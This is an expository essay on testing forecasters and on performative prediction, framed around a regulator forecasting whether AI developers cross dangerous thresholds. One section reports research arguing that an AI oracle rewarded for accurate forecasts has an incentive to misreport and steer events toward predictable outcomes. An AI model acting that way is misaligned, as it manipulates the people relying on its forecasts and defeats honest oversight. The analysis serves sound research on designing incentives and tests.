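Regulators often have several forecasters to choose from, and an ignorant forecaster may not know what the others will say. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one with any desired reliability within a fixed number of rounds. The test essentially multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened and compares the two products. If forecaster A knows the truth, forecaster B's product divided by A's has an expected value of at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that B's product ever reaches 20 times A's is at most 5%.

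Feinberg and Colin Stewart's test groups the rounds by what both forecasters said and checks whether each is calibrated within every group. In the rain example, it rained every time one forecaster said 100% and the other said 50%. The forecaster who said 50% is calibrated when tested alone but fails this cross-check.

Both tests use only the forecasts actually made, but they depend on at least one forecaster knowing the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none does, forecasters can still pass a comparative test without coordinating. The rivals' methods also have to stay secret, because a forecaster who knows a rival's method and how the regulator will compare them faces a known test, and Sandroni's theorem applies again.

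### Paying only those who can learn

A regulator could also try to design a contract that only real experts would accept. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) defines an expert as someone who can find things out, not someone who already knows the probabilities. In its contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome that seems least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

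Suppose the chance of the event is either 75% or 25%, and the forecaster considers both equally likely. The payment is 37 and the penalty 80. A charlatan who cannot investigate has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to lose 3 and refuses the offer. An expert can spend 4 on a study that identifies the right probability three times out of four. The expert then names the outcome that the study suggests is less likely, which reduces the chance of the penalty to 3/8. The expected penalty is now 30, so the expert expects to gain 3 after paying for the study.

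However, a charlatan who is 90% sure that the chance is 75% would accept, because they would expect a penalty of only 24. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if every expert would accept a contract, charlatans with certain beliefs would accept it too. If experts could not learn anything new, such a contract would not deter any charlatan.

### Calibeating

A forecaster with knowledge of the subject might hesitate to use a calibration procedure, because following it could mean ignoring that knowledge. Foster and Hart's solution, which they call calibeating, is to beat another forecaster's Brier score by at least that forecaster's squared calibration error, K.

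When the other forecaster announces a number, the calibeater announces how often the event happened on earlier occasions with the same number. Against the forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one, the calibeater might say 50% the first time each number comes up, and from then on says 100% after hearing 75% and 0% after hearing 25%. The calibeater's Brier score is 0.05 after ten days and 0.005 after a hundred, while the original forecaster's is 0.0625 both times.

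For T forecasts in which the other forecaster uses m different numbers, Foster and Hart prove that

calibeater's Brier score ≤ other forecaster's R + m × (ln T + 1) / T

The last term is the extra error the calibeater makes while learning. When a number comes up for the nth time, the calibeater has only n − 1 earlier results to learn from, which adds at most about 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows like a logarithm. The guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes and forecasts, even if an adversary chooses both. Moving each forecast slightly towards 50% cuts the last term to a quarter.

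If the other forecaster uses the eleven values 0%, 10%, ..., 100%, this smaller term is about 0.02 after 1,000 rounds. After forty rounds it is 0.32, so the guarantee is weaker than the score of 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. The calibeater can also combine several forecasters by grouping rounds according to the combination of answers they gave, but three forecasters with eleven values each produce 1,331 possible groups.

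The simple method does not guarantee that the calibeater is calibrated, so Foster and Hart also give a randomised version that does. An expert can use this version to become calibrated while keeping the benefit of the original grouping. But calibeating shows that a good Brier score need not reflect the forecaster's own knowledge, since a calibeater knows nothing about the weather and borrows someone else's groups. A regulator who wants to reward expertise should therefore collect all forecasts at the same time, so that nobody can copy.

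### Secret tests and honest forecasters

One reply to the manipulability theorems is that they assume the forecaster knows the test. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* illustrates why this matters with a small example. Over two quarters there are four possible histories: event–event, event–none, none–event and none–none. The regulator secretly picks one and rejects a theory only if that history occurs and the theory gave it a probability below 5/8. A true theory therefore passes with a probability of at least 3/8. A forecaster who knows which history the regulator picked can ensure a pass by giving it a probability of 5/8. But no theory can give 5/8 to two histories, so however the forecaster randomises, at least one of the four gets 5/8 or more with a probability of at most 1/4. If the regulator picks that history and it occurs, the forecaster passes with a probability of at most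 1/4.

Secrecy helps less if the forecaster can guess how the regulator chooses. If the regulator picks one of the four histories at random with equal odds, any theory passes at least 75% of the time, because the chosen history occurs only a quarter of the time. More generally, the manipulability theorems still apply if the forecaster knows how likely the regulator is to select each test. But Olszewski and Sandroni show that no ignorant forecaster can guarantee a real chance against every test that passes the truth at least half the time. A regulator whose choice is hard to predict therefore keeps some power to expose ignorance.

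Another reply is that many forecasters are not trying to game the test. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, and these came true 15% of the time. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, and these came true 12% of the time. These pundits failed a test they could eventually have passed by keeping a simple tally, so they were presumably saying what they believed.

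This reply seems right about forecasters who explain their reasoning and gain nothing from passing. Their good record is evidence of knowledge, since people who honestly report mistaken beliefs often fail. A good record is much weaker evidence when it comes from a company whose licence depends on the test. Failing is informative in both cases, because a forecaster who gave the correct probabilities would rarely fail.

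### When the developer reacts to the forecasts

All these results assume there is a truth for an expert to know. There still is one if the developer reacts only to earlier forecasts, because an expert who understands the developer can work out the probability for the next quarter from the forecasts and outcomes so far. An ignorant forecaster can also still manipulate tests by hiding the current random draw. The comparative tests and the test of sharp forecasts can therefore still work. A test of whole theories can too, provided the regulator keeps the theory sealed and reveals each forecast only after its quarter is over.

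If the developer sees the current forecast before acting, an expert may have no correct number to announce, as happens under the blunt rule. Both the expert and the ignorant forecaster then lose the guarantee of passing. Failing the test shows that the published numbers were wrong, but it doesn't show that the forecaster was ignorant.

Refinement also stops being a sign of knowledge. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin each quarter to choose between 40% and 60%, and the developer follows the blunt rule. The event happens every time after 40% and never after 60%, so the refinement score is a perfect 0. A developer that treats forecasts as targets can even produce a good Brier score. If the forecaster chooses between 10% and 90% by coin toss and the developer always makes the more likely outcome come true, the Brier score is 0.01. The forecaster gets this score by influencing the developer,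 without needing to understand AI systems. This forecaster would also pass the test of sharp forecasts, since every round multiplies the product by 1.8.

Comparisons between rival forecasters are harder to interpret when developers react to the forecasts, because the right probability may depend on both forecasts, and neither forecaster knows the other's when choosing a number. Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract also assumes that naming an outcome does not affect its probability.

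The calibeating guarantee still holds, because it covers every sequence of outcomes and forecasts, and the simple method makes no random draw that would have to be hidden from the developer. If the developer reacts to the coin-tosser's forecasts, a calibeater soon learns to forecast 100% when the coin-tosser forecasts 40%, and 0% when the coin-tosser forecasts 60%. But if the regulator publishes the calibeater's forecasts and the developer applies the blunt rule to those instead, every forecast misses by at least 0.5 and the Brier score cannot fall below 0.25. The guarantee's inequality is still satisfied, because the coin-tosser's groups no longer separate the quarters with an event from those without one.

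## The view that a forecast must account for its own effect

A forecaster who expects the developer to react can try to predict the reaction and publish a number that will still be right after it. Such a number may not exist. Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can lead people to act in ways that falsify it. In 1954, two papers, one by Herbert Simon and the other by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts this debate and provides an efficient way to find such forecasts, which the 1954 papers lacked.

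### Numbers that are still right after publication

The response function g gives the probability g(p) of the event once the forecast p is public. A forecast is right if

g(p) = p

and mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of g. If g is continuous, it has at least one. At a forecast of 0% the probability cannot be below the forecast, and at 100% it cannot be above it. Somewhere in between, g(p) − p must therefore pass through zero. (The same argument gives a defensive forecaster a price at which Skeptic does not bet.) For events with more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

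Suppose a developer's engineers treat the forecast as a target, so that

g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

The forecast tends to be self-fulfilling because a higher forecast makes the event more likely. In this example, a forecast of 30% raises the probability to 45%. If the forecaster then publishes 45%, the probability rises to 52.5%. Only a forecast of 60% equals the probability that results from publishing it.

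Now suppose instead that a high forecast makes the regulator stricter and the developer more careful, so that

g(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p

This tendency is self-defeating. A forecast of 90% lowers the probability to 45%, and a forecast of 45% raises it to 67.5%. Again, only a forecast of 60% matches the probability it produces.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give medical examples of a self-fulfilling and a self-defeating prediction. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that prevents it. The first model will look accurate and the second inaccurate, although the second did more good.

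A response function can also have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect others to, and the probability of a run is

g(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once published. The newspaper could honestly publish either 10% or 90%, and its choice would largely decide whether the bank survives.

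The blunt rule has no fixed point. Its response jumps at 50%, so the argument from continuity does not apply.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they used models to make decisions about people. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the field its name and its two main concepts, which apply to any measure of loss. For a single yes-or-no forecast and the Brier score, the expected loss after publishing p is

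risk(p) = (g(p) − p)² + g(p) × (1 − g(p))

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. The second is the variance of the outcome, which is largest when the probability is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain.

A forecast is performatively stable if no other number would have scored better against the outcomes that the forecast produced. Under the Brier score, such a forecast is a fixed point. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the lowest risk when every possible forecast is scored against the outcomes it would itself produce. An optimal forecast may include some error if publishing it makes outcomes more predictable.

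Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For example, if the forecast probability of heads is p, the actual probability might be 0.6 + 0.2p. The table compares this coin with the other examples.

| Response | Stable forecast | Its risk | Optimal forecast | Actual probability after it | Its risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 0.3 + 0.5p | 60% | 0.240 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |
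| Caution, 0.9 − 0.5p | 60% | 0.240 | 57.5% | 61.3% | 0.239 |
| Biased coin, 0.6 + 0.2p | 75% | 0.188 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |
| Bank run | 10%, 60% or 90% | 0.09, 0.24 or 0.09 | 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

When the engineers treat the forecast as a target, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, which is wrong by 20 percentage points. In the bank example, the newspaper gets its best expected score by announcing that a run is certain.

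A forecaster who does not know g can look for a stable forecast by publishing a number, observing how often the event happens, publishing that frequency, and repeating. Perdomo and colleagues call the general form of this procedure repeated risk minimisation and prove that it converges quickly if the loss function is smooth and strongly curved and the outcomes do not respond too strongly to the forecast. For the Brier score and a single probability, the last condition means that moving the forecast by one percentage point must move the probability by less than one point.

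In the caution example the slope is −0.5, and the forecasts run 90%, 45%, 67.5%, 56.3%, 61.9%, approaching 60%. If the response were g(p) = 1 − p, they would alternate between 90% and 10% forever and never reach the fixed point at 50%. In the bank example the procedure ends at 10% from any starting point below 60% and at 90% from any starting point above it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that even under the right conditions the procedure reaches the stable point only in the limit, so users stop once the changes become small.

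Perdomo and colleagues also show that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal forecasts are close together. Without those conditions, the two can be far apart. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* when they argue that researchers should minimise the risk directly.

All of this depends on the 2020 framework's assumption that publishing the same forecast at two different times leads to the same distribution of outcomes. That may be roughly true of a bank's customers from one month to the next, but a developer that has been through three rounds of forecasts and interventions probably will not respond to the fourth as it did to the first.

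### Calibration without knowing the response

The guarantee in Perdomo's 2025 paper is weaker than optimality, but it holds under weaker conditions than those in the earlier work. Each case has features x, such as the size of a training run. The forecaster uses a rule f, which may be randomized, to turn x into a forecast p. The outcome y then follows a probability distribution that may depend on x and p in any way.

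The rule is ε-performatively multicalibrated with respect to a collection C of test functions if

| E[c(x, p) × (y − p)] | ≤ ε for every c in C

The expectation is over the outcomes that occur once the forecasts are public. In betting terms, c(x, p) is the number of tickets Skeptic buys after seeing the features and the forecast. The condition limits the average profit or loss of every strategy in the collection.

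The strictness of this requirement depends on C. If C contains only the constant function 1, the average forecast must match the overall frequency of the event. This is the guarantee considered by Simon, and by Grunberg and Modigliani. If C includes a function that equals 1 when the forecast is 30% and the training run is large, and 0 otherwise, the event must occur in 30% of the large runs that receive a 30% forecast. If C contains every bounded function, each forecast must equal the true probability of the event given the features and the forecast itself.

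For yes-or-no events, Perdomo shows that the definition is equivalent to a condition called outcome indistinguishability. It requires a fixed set of tests to give nearly the same average results on the real outcomes as on artificial outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. An observer limited to those tests might conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence on events.

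To find such a rule, Perdomo starts from an online algorithm, meaning one that makes a forecast, sees the outcome and adjusts before the next round. The algorithm must keep the total

| Σ c(x(t), p(t)) × (y(t) − p(t)) |

below some limit, Regret(T), for every test in C, even if an adversary picks the features and outcomes. The K29 algorithm does this for many collections of continuous tests. The conversion then has three steps:

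1. Run the online algorithm for n rounds on real cases, publishing each forecast and recording what happens. In every round the algorithm has a definite rule for turning features into a forecast.
2. Keep all n rules.
3. For each new case, pick one of the n rules at random, with equal chances, and publish its forecast.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting forecaster satisfies, for every c in C,

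| E[c(x, p) × (y − p)] | ≤ Regret(n)/n + 4 × √((log |C| + log(1/δ)) / n)

where |C| is the number of tests, each with values between −1 and 1.

The first term is the average error that the online algorithm left in the n training rounds. The second accounts for the difference between the recorded errors and the expected errors of the rules, which arises because each training outcome was a random draw from the response to that round's forecast. These differences average zero in every round, given the past, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far their sum can be from zero. The logarithm of |C| appears because the bound has to hold for all the tests at once.

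For a finite collection C of continuous tests, K29 makes the first term √(|C|/n). With ten tests and δ = 5%, the whole bound is almost 2 after forty rounds, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 1. It falls to 0.1 after about 15,300 rounds. Perdomo notes that no method can improve on the 1/√n rate in general, because even a coin's bias can't be estimated at a faster rate.

The proof does not require the response to be continuous. Most earlier work on stable forecasts assumed that similar forecasts lead to similar outcomes, which excludes anyone who acts only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level. The theorem also covers the regulator who intervenes at 50%. When no single number is right, the converted forecaster chooses randomly among several.

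The theorem also assumes that the features of each case are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that the response to a given forecast and set of features stays the same. AI developers violate both assumptions. Their training runs tend to grow from year to year, so next year's features do not come from the same distribution as last year's. A developer that learns how the regulator uses forecasts will change its response.

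Suppose the algorithm learned its rules while the response was 0.3 + 0.5p, and its forecasts settled near 60%. The developer then comes to fear regulation, which changes the response to 0.9 − 0.8p. The converted forecaster still forecasts about 60%, but the event now happens only about 42% of the time. An online algorithm that kept running would adjust to the errors and move towards the new fixed point, 50%.

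The online algorithm's own guarantee needs neither assumption, because it holds against an adversary. The practical advice for forecasting a developer is therefore to skip steps 2 and 3 and keep updating indefinitely, although the forecaster then loses the guarantee about the next case.

### A calibrated forecaster with almost the worst possible score

Perdomo's second result concerns whether such forecasts are any good. The example has no features, only a response function that always moves slightly past the forecast in the direction of the middle:

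g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is more than 0.5

No single forecast is right, because the event's probability always differs from the forecast by one percentage point. But a forecaster can toss a coin to choose between 50% and a slightly higher number, such as 50.1%. If the forecast is 50%, the event has a 51% chance, and if it is 50.1%, the event has a 49.1% chance. The average forecast and the average probability are then both 50.05%.

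For a test c, the expected profit is

0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.501))

If c is continuous, this gain shrinks to zero as the higher forecast approaches 50%. For instance, a Skeptic who moves steadily from buying one ticket at 49% to selling one at 51% makes an average of 0.0005 per round, and the forecaster can reduce this further by lowering the higher forecast to 50.01%. Only a Skeptic with a sharp cut-off, who buys at 50% and sells at anything higher, keeps making 0.01 per round.

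So the forecaster passes every continuous test to any desired accuracy, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, as it would be for a fair coin. That is within about 0.0001 of the worst any forecast could do. A forecaster who always said 0% would have an expected squared error of 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time, and always saying 100% would do equally well.

The example is artificial, since few events follow a forecast almost point for point. But it shows that calibration leads to stability rather than optimality, even when a much better forecast exists. Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no events, any rule that is performatively multicalibrated with respect to a suitable set of tests is also performatively stable, with at most twice the error.

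Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should steer events and not only match them. But if the event is a model crossing a dangerous threshold, a forecast of 0% that makes the crossing very rare scores just as well on squared error as a forecast of 100% that makes it almost certain. Perdomo points out that one can choose a loss function that also penalises bad outcomes. A regulator who wants forecasts to influence the developer would have to do this openly, because a score for accuracy does not favour safe outcomes over dangerous ones.

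### The incentive to steer

Oesterheld and colleagues see steering as a danger in a very capable AI system that only answers questions about the future, which some researchers regard as safer than one that acts. If its designers reward it for accurate forecasts, it has a reason to choose forecasts that make the world easier to predict.

Normally a forecaster paid by the Brier score does best by reporting honestly. Such payment schemes are called strictly proper scoring rules, and the logarithmic score is another. Honesty pays under these rules as long as the forecast does not affect the event. When it does, the best forecast strictly between 0 and 100% satisfies

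p − g(p) = g′(p) × (p − 0.5)

where g′ is the slope of the response. The formula comes from setting the derivative of the risk to zero. The left-hand side is the error in the forecast, so the forecaster reports honestly only if the response happens to be flat at that point or the forecast is exactly 50%. If the tendency is self-fulfilling, the forecaster exaggerates. If it is self-defeating, the forecaster understates how far the probability is from 50%. In both cases the forecast pushes the true probability away from 50%, towards a more predictable outcome.

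Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. For each rule, there is a response function with a single fixed point and a slope below 1 for which the honest forecast does not get the highest expected score. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the forecast between the extremes with the highest expected score is honest with probability zero.

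The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecaster has. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the error is at most half the steepest slope of the response. If a developer hardly reacts, with a slope of 0.1, the error is at most five percentage points. The researchers also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. On average, the highest-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point.

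For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the slope can in theory choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as desired. But under any such rule, the penalty for an error must vary enormously between probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even with two outcomes, these rules give the forecaster a strong preference for either the highest or the lowest fixed point when several exist.

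Another approach treats the probability of the event as given and rewards the forecaster only for matching the outcomes. Repeated risk minimisation does this, and so do some learning algorithms that minimise regret. They end up near a fixed point, and which one depends on the starting point, not on the forecaster's interest. Prediction markets behave similarly if every trader is small, because someone who can barely move the price has nothing to gain from trying to influence the event through it.

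These results matter more for a forecaster whose income or training depends on a score than for one who only wants to be right. A regulator who pays forecasters by the Brier score would be wise to ask whether the developer reads the forecasts and how strongly it reacts to them.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

Forecasters can often avoid the problem by forecasting what will happen under a stated condition. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the Covid-19 pandemic as an example. If a forecast of many infections leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few infections leads it to do nothing, every forecast is wrong. But a forecaster can publish both a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The government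 then imposes distancing, and both numbers are right. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of pollution.

The forecaster in the quarterly case could likewise publish one probability that applies if the regulator intervenes and another that applies if it does not. If the developer responds only to the regulator's decision, publishing the two probabilities does not change either of them.

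Boeken and colleagues state exactly when a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and ask whether the condition blocks every connection between the forecast and the outcome. If it does, the probability of the outcome given the condition does not depend on the forecast, so a correct conditional forecast exists. Otherwise, no correct forecast exists for at least one response consistent with the diagram.

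The forecast could remain connected to the event in two ways. First, it could have a direct effect, because engineers may adopt the forecast as a target even if the regulator does nothing. The forecaster would then have to include the developer's training plans in the condition. Second, the intervention and the event could share a hidden cause. Suppose the regulator sometimes receives a private warning and then intervenes even after a low forecast. An intervention would then be a sign of danger after a low forecast but routine after a high one, so the probability of the event given an intervention would still depend on the forecast.

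A conditional forecast can also contain numbers that nobody can check. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right for every condition that can still occur once the forecast is public, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the conditions that can no longer occur. If the regulator always intervenes after a certain pair of numbers, the number for "no intervention" can be wrong and the forecast can still be observationally correct.

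When a forecast influences which action is taken, a forecaster can improve its score by misreporting. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, a decision-maker chooses between action A, which succeeds with probability 50%, and action B, which succeeds with probability 25%. The decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to A and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 20% for A and 25% for B leads the decision-maker to B, which halves the chance of success. The forecaster's expected Brier score nevertheless improves to about 0.19, because the forecast for B is correct and the false forecast for A is never tested.

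Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot reliably reward even observationally correct forecasts when nothing restricts how the forecast affects the choice of action. They propose two solutions.

The first is to give the forecaster the decision-maker's own payoff plus an accuracy bonus too small to make a worse action attractive. If success is worth 1 in the example, the two actions differ by 0.25 in expected value, so a maximum bonus of 0.2 is small enough. With a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − Brier score), the honest forecaster expects 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, and the dishonest one expects about 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The scheme assumes that the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best according to the forecast, and that the condition blocks the forecast's other effects.

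The second is to score only the forecaster's error and not the unpredictability of the outcome. For a forecast f and n outcomes under the same condition, of which a share r were events, the estimated squared error is

(f − r)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1)

If the forecast was 20% and four of ten outcomes were events, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.027 = 0.013, where the subtracted term corrects for the part of the gap that chance alone would produce. The forecaster no longer gains from making events more predictable, which removes the reason to steer them. But the formula needs at least two outcomes for the same forecast and condition, and a forecast about one developer's next model produces only one.

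An older proposal by Yiling Chen and colleagues gives every action some chance of happening and divides each score by that chance. A forecast for an action with a 5% chance then counts twenty times as much when the action occurs, which penalizes false reports about unlikely actions. For AI regulation, this would mean occasionally deciding at random whether to leave a possibly dangerous model alone, which few regulators could defend.

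### When the condition fails

The best-known conditional forecasts of AI come from the AI Futures Project, which estimates when AI will automate AI research. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. The forecasters clarified that these dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, some of them had made that assumption while the group's supplementary material implied the opposite, so the same date could have had two meanings.

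The condition appeared again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they called for a pause or substantial slowdown in frontier development, followed by an international agreement. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) also recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

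Forecasting one thing and campaigning to prevent it is consistent, since the forecast describes what would happen without the slowdown. Such a forecast is also a sensible way to inform a government that is deciding whether to act. But if the campaign succeeds, the forecast no longer applies, and the system's failure to arrive in 2027 would not show whether the forecasters had been right.

A betting test can handle void forecasts by returning Skeptic's stake when the condition fails. If the forecast is the correct probability given the condition, the bet still has an expected profit of zero, so Ville's inequality still holds. Evidence grows more slowly because void rounds do not count.

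The remaining rounds are harder to interpret, because developers' reactions affect which rounds remain. A forecaster might make 100 forecasts of 60%, all on the condition of no slowdown. In half the cases the technology is close and would arrive with probability 90% if nobody slowed down. In the other half it is further away and would arrive with probability 30%. The forecasts are right on average. But developers can see when the technology is close, and they slow down in 40 of those 50 cases. The technology arrives in about 24 of the 60 cases left, or 40%, so the forecaster appears to have overestimated the probability by 20 percentage points.

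The difficulty is that "if there is no slowdown" can be read in two ways. The 60% is how often the outcome would occur if nobody slowed down in any of the cases. The 40% is how often it occurred in the cases where nobody slowed down, and only this figure can be read directly from the record. Boeken and colleagues avoid the difference in their main results by assuming that no hidden cause affects both the condition and the outcome. That assumption fails when developers slow down because they foresee what would otherwise happen, and these are the developers a regulator would most want. A forecaster should therefore state which of the two probabilities a forecast gives.

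A vague condition also lets forecasters declare an inconvenient result void if they interpret the condition after the deadline. For example, Anthropic's two-month postponement of a training run was deliberate, but people could disagree about whether it was substantial. The forecasters could prevent this dispute by defining "substantial" beforehand, for instance as a delay of more than 90 days at the leading company, and naming someone else to apply the definition.

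A regulator will usually also want to know how likely the event is with no condition attached. The forecaster can calculate this from the conditional forecasts and the chance of a slowdown, but that chance depends on what the forecaster publishes. Suppose the event has a 60% probability without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is equal to the published unconditional forecast p. Then

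g(p) = 0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p = 0.6 − 0.5p

and the only forecast that is right after publication is 40%. The conditional numbers supply the 60% and the 10%, but the forecaster still has to estimate how governments and companies will react to the headline figure.

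## Does the developer see the forecast before acting?

The four views differ in what they assume the developer knows when it acts, and the term "adaptive adversary" can obscure this difference. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) uses the term for an adversary that reacts to past forecasts but has not seen the current one. In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024), Nature sees the current forecast before it chooses the outcome. A method that keeps a forecaster calibrated against the first adversary may fail against the second.

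### What survives as the developer learns more

| What Reality has seen before it chooses | Ordinary calibration | Smooth calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Past forecasts and outcomes only | Yes, if the forecaster randomises | Yes, even without randomising |
| The forecaster's method as well | Yes, if the forecaster randomises | Yes, even without randomising |
| The odds of the current draw | Yes, if the draw itself stays hidden | Yes, even without randomising |
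| The published number | No; Reality can hold the error at 0.5 or more | Yes, with a suitable deterministic method |

The two middle rows are nearly the same because anyone who knows the method and the past can work out the odds of the next draw. In *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025), the adversary sees those odds directly. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) slightly improves the classical guarantee but keeps its condition that the adversary cannot observe the current draw.

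Knowing only past forecasts gives the developer little power. Ji and Gu show that the smallest total smooth calibration error a forecaster can guarantee over T rounds grows like √T, whether the adversary reacts to earlier forecasts or fixes every outcome in advance. Their reacting adversary makes the event more likely whenever more events have occurred than the forecasts predicted, which penalizes a forecaster who shades the next forecast to cancel earlier errors. They prove that this adversary can force an average error of at least about 0.006 after 100 rounds, though the best forecaster's error may be higher. A developer that sees the current forecast before acting can force an ordinary calibration error of 0.5.

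The guarantee in the last row covers more than smooth calibration. Marx and Kuleshov prove that a deterministic forecaster can satisfy any bounded measure of calibration that changes continuously with the forecast and averages zero when outcomes are drawn from the forecasts. The error shrinks like 1/√T. They note that smoothing a discontinuous measure over an arbitrarily narrow range makes it continuous. Such smoothing is little help to a regulator with a cut-off at 50%, because the forecasts can cluster inside that narrow range.

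The "no" in the last row is a worst case. If the developer's reaction varies gradually with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after publication, and a forecaster who finds it can be calibrated in the ordinary sense. Always reacting by the same rule is not enough to ensure this, since the blunt rule is also fixed. When a developer follows the blunt rule, Perdomo's guarantee can hold only for continuous tests.

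### The regulator's case over 100 rounds

Suppose the forecaster draws 49% or 51% with equal probability each quarter, and the developer crosses the threshold only when the published forecast is below 50%. Over 100 rounds, or 25 years, each number comes up about 50 times.

If the forecaster publishes the draw before the developer acts, an event follows each of the 50 forecasts of 49% and none of the forecasts of 51%. Each forecast is off by 0.51, so the calibration error is 0.51.

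A continuous test reaches a very different verdict. Ji and Gu define the smooth calibration error as the largest total of

f(p) × (y − p)

that any weighting f can produce, where f lies between −1 and 1 and may change no faster than the forecast does. The weights at 49% and 51% can therefore differ by at most 0.02. The errors of +0.51 and −0.51 almost cancel, leaving an average of 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.02, or about 0.005 per round.

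The table compares this with two cases in which the draw stays sealed until the developer has acted.

| Case | Events after 49% | Events after 51% | Ordinary error | Smooth error per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw published first | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| Draw sealed, developer always crosses | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Draw sealed, developer crosses in half the rounds | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

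The last row assumes an exactly even split. If the developer tossed a coin each time, luck alone would typically produce an ordinary error of about 0.06 after 100 rounds.

The smooth error depends on how widely the test pools forecasts. With Foster and Hart's tent-shaped weights and a width of five percentage points, the error in the published case is still 0.13. If the forecasts were drawn from 49.9% and 50.1% instead, the error would fall to 0.01, although the developer would behave the same way.

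To restore calibration, the forecaster has to learn from the results as well as hide the drawn forecast until the developer acts. The second row shows that hiding the draw is not enough if the odds of drawing each forecast stay fixed. If the developer always crosses, the forecasts have to rise towards 100%. If events happen about half the time, the forecaster can stay near 50% and adjust the odds. Foster and Hart's simple rule adjusts them in much the same way as Foster's tally, by drawing each of two neighbouring forecasts with a probability proportional to the other's error.

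Suppose the event has followed 31 of the 50 forecasts of 49% and 24 of the 50 forecasts of 51%. The observed frequencies are 62% and 48%, so the errors are +13 and −3 percentage points. The forecaster now announces 51% with probability 13/16, or about 81%, and 49% otherwise. A developer that cannot see which forecast was drawn before it acts then has almost nothing to gain by choosing one outcome over the other.

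The regulator would learn something different from each record. In the published case, the ordinary error of 0.51 means the regulator should not treat 49% and 51% as probabilities. The small smooth error shows only that the event happened in about half of the quarters with forecasts near 50%. The regulator could use that to estimate how many crossings to expect over a decade, but not to decide when to intervene.

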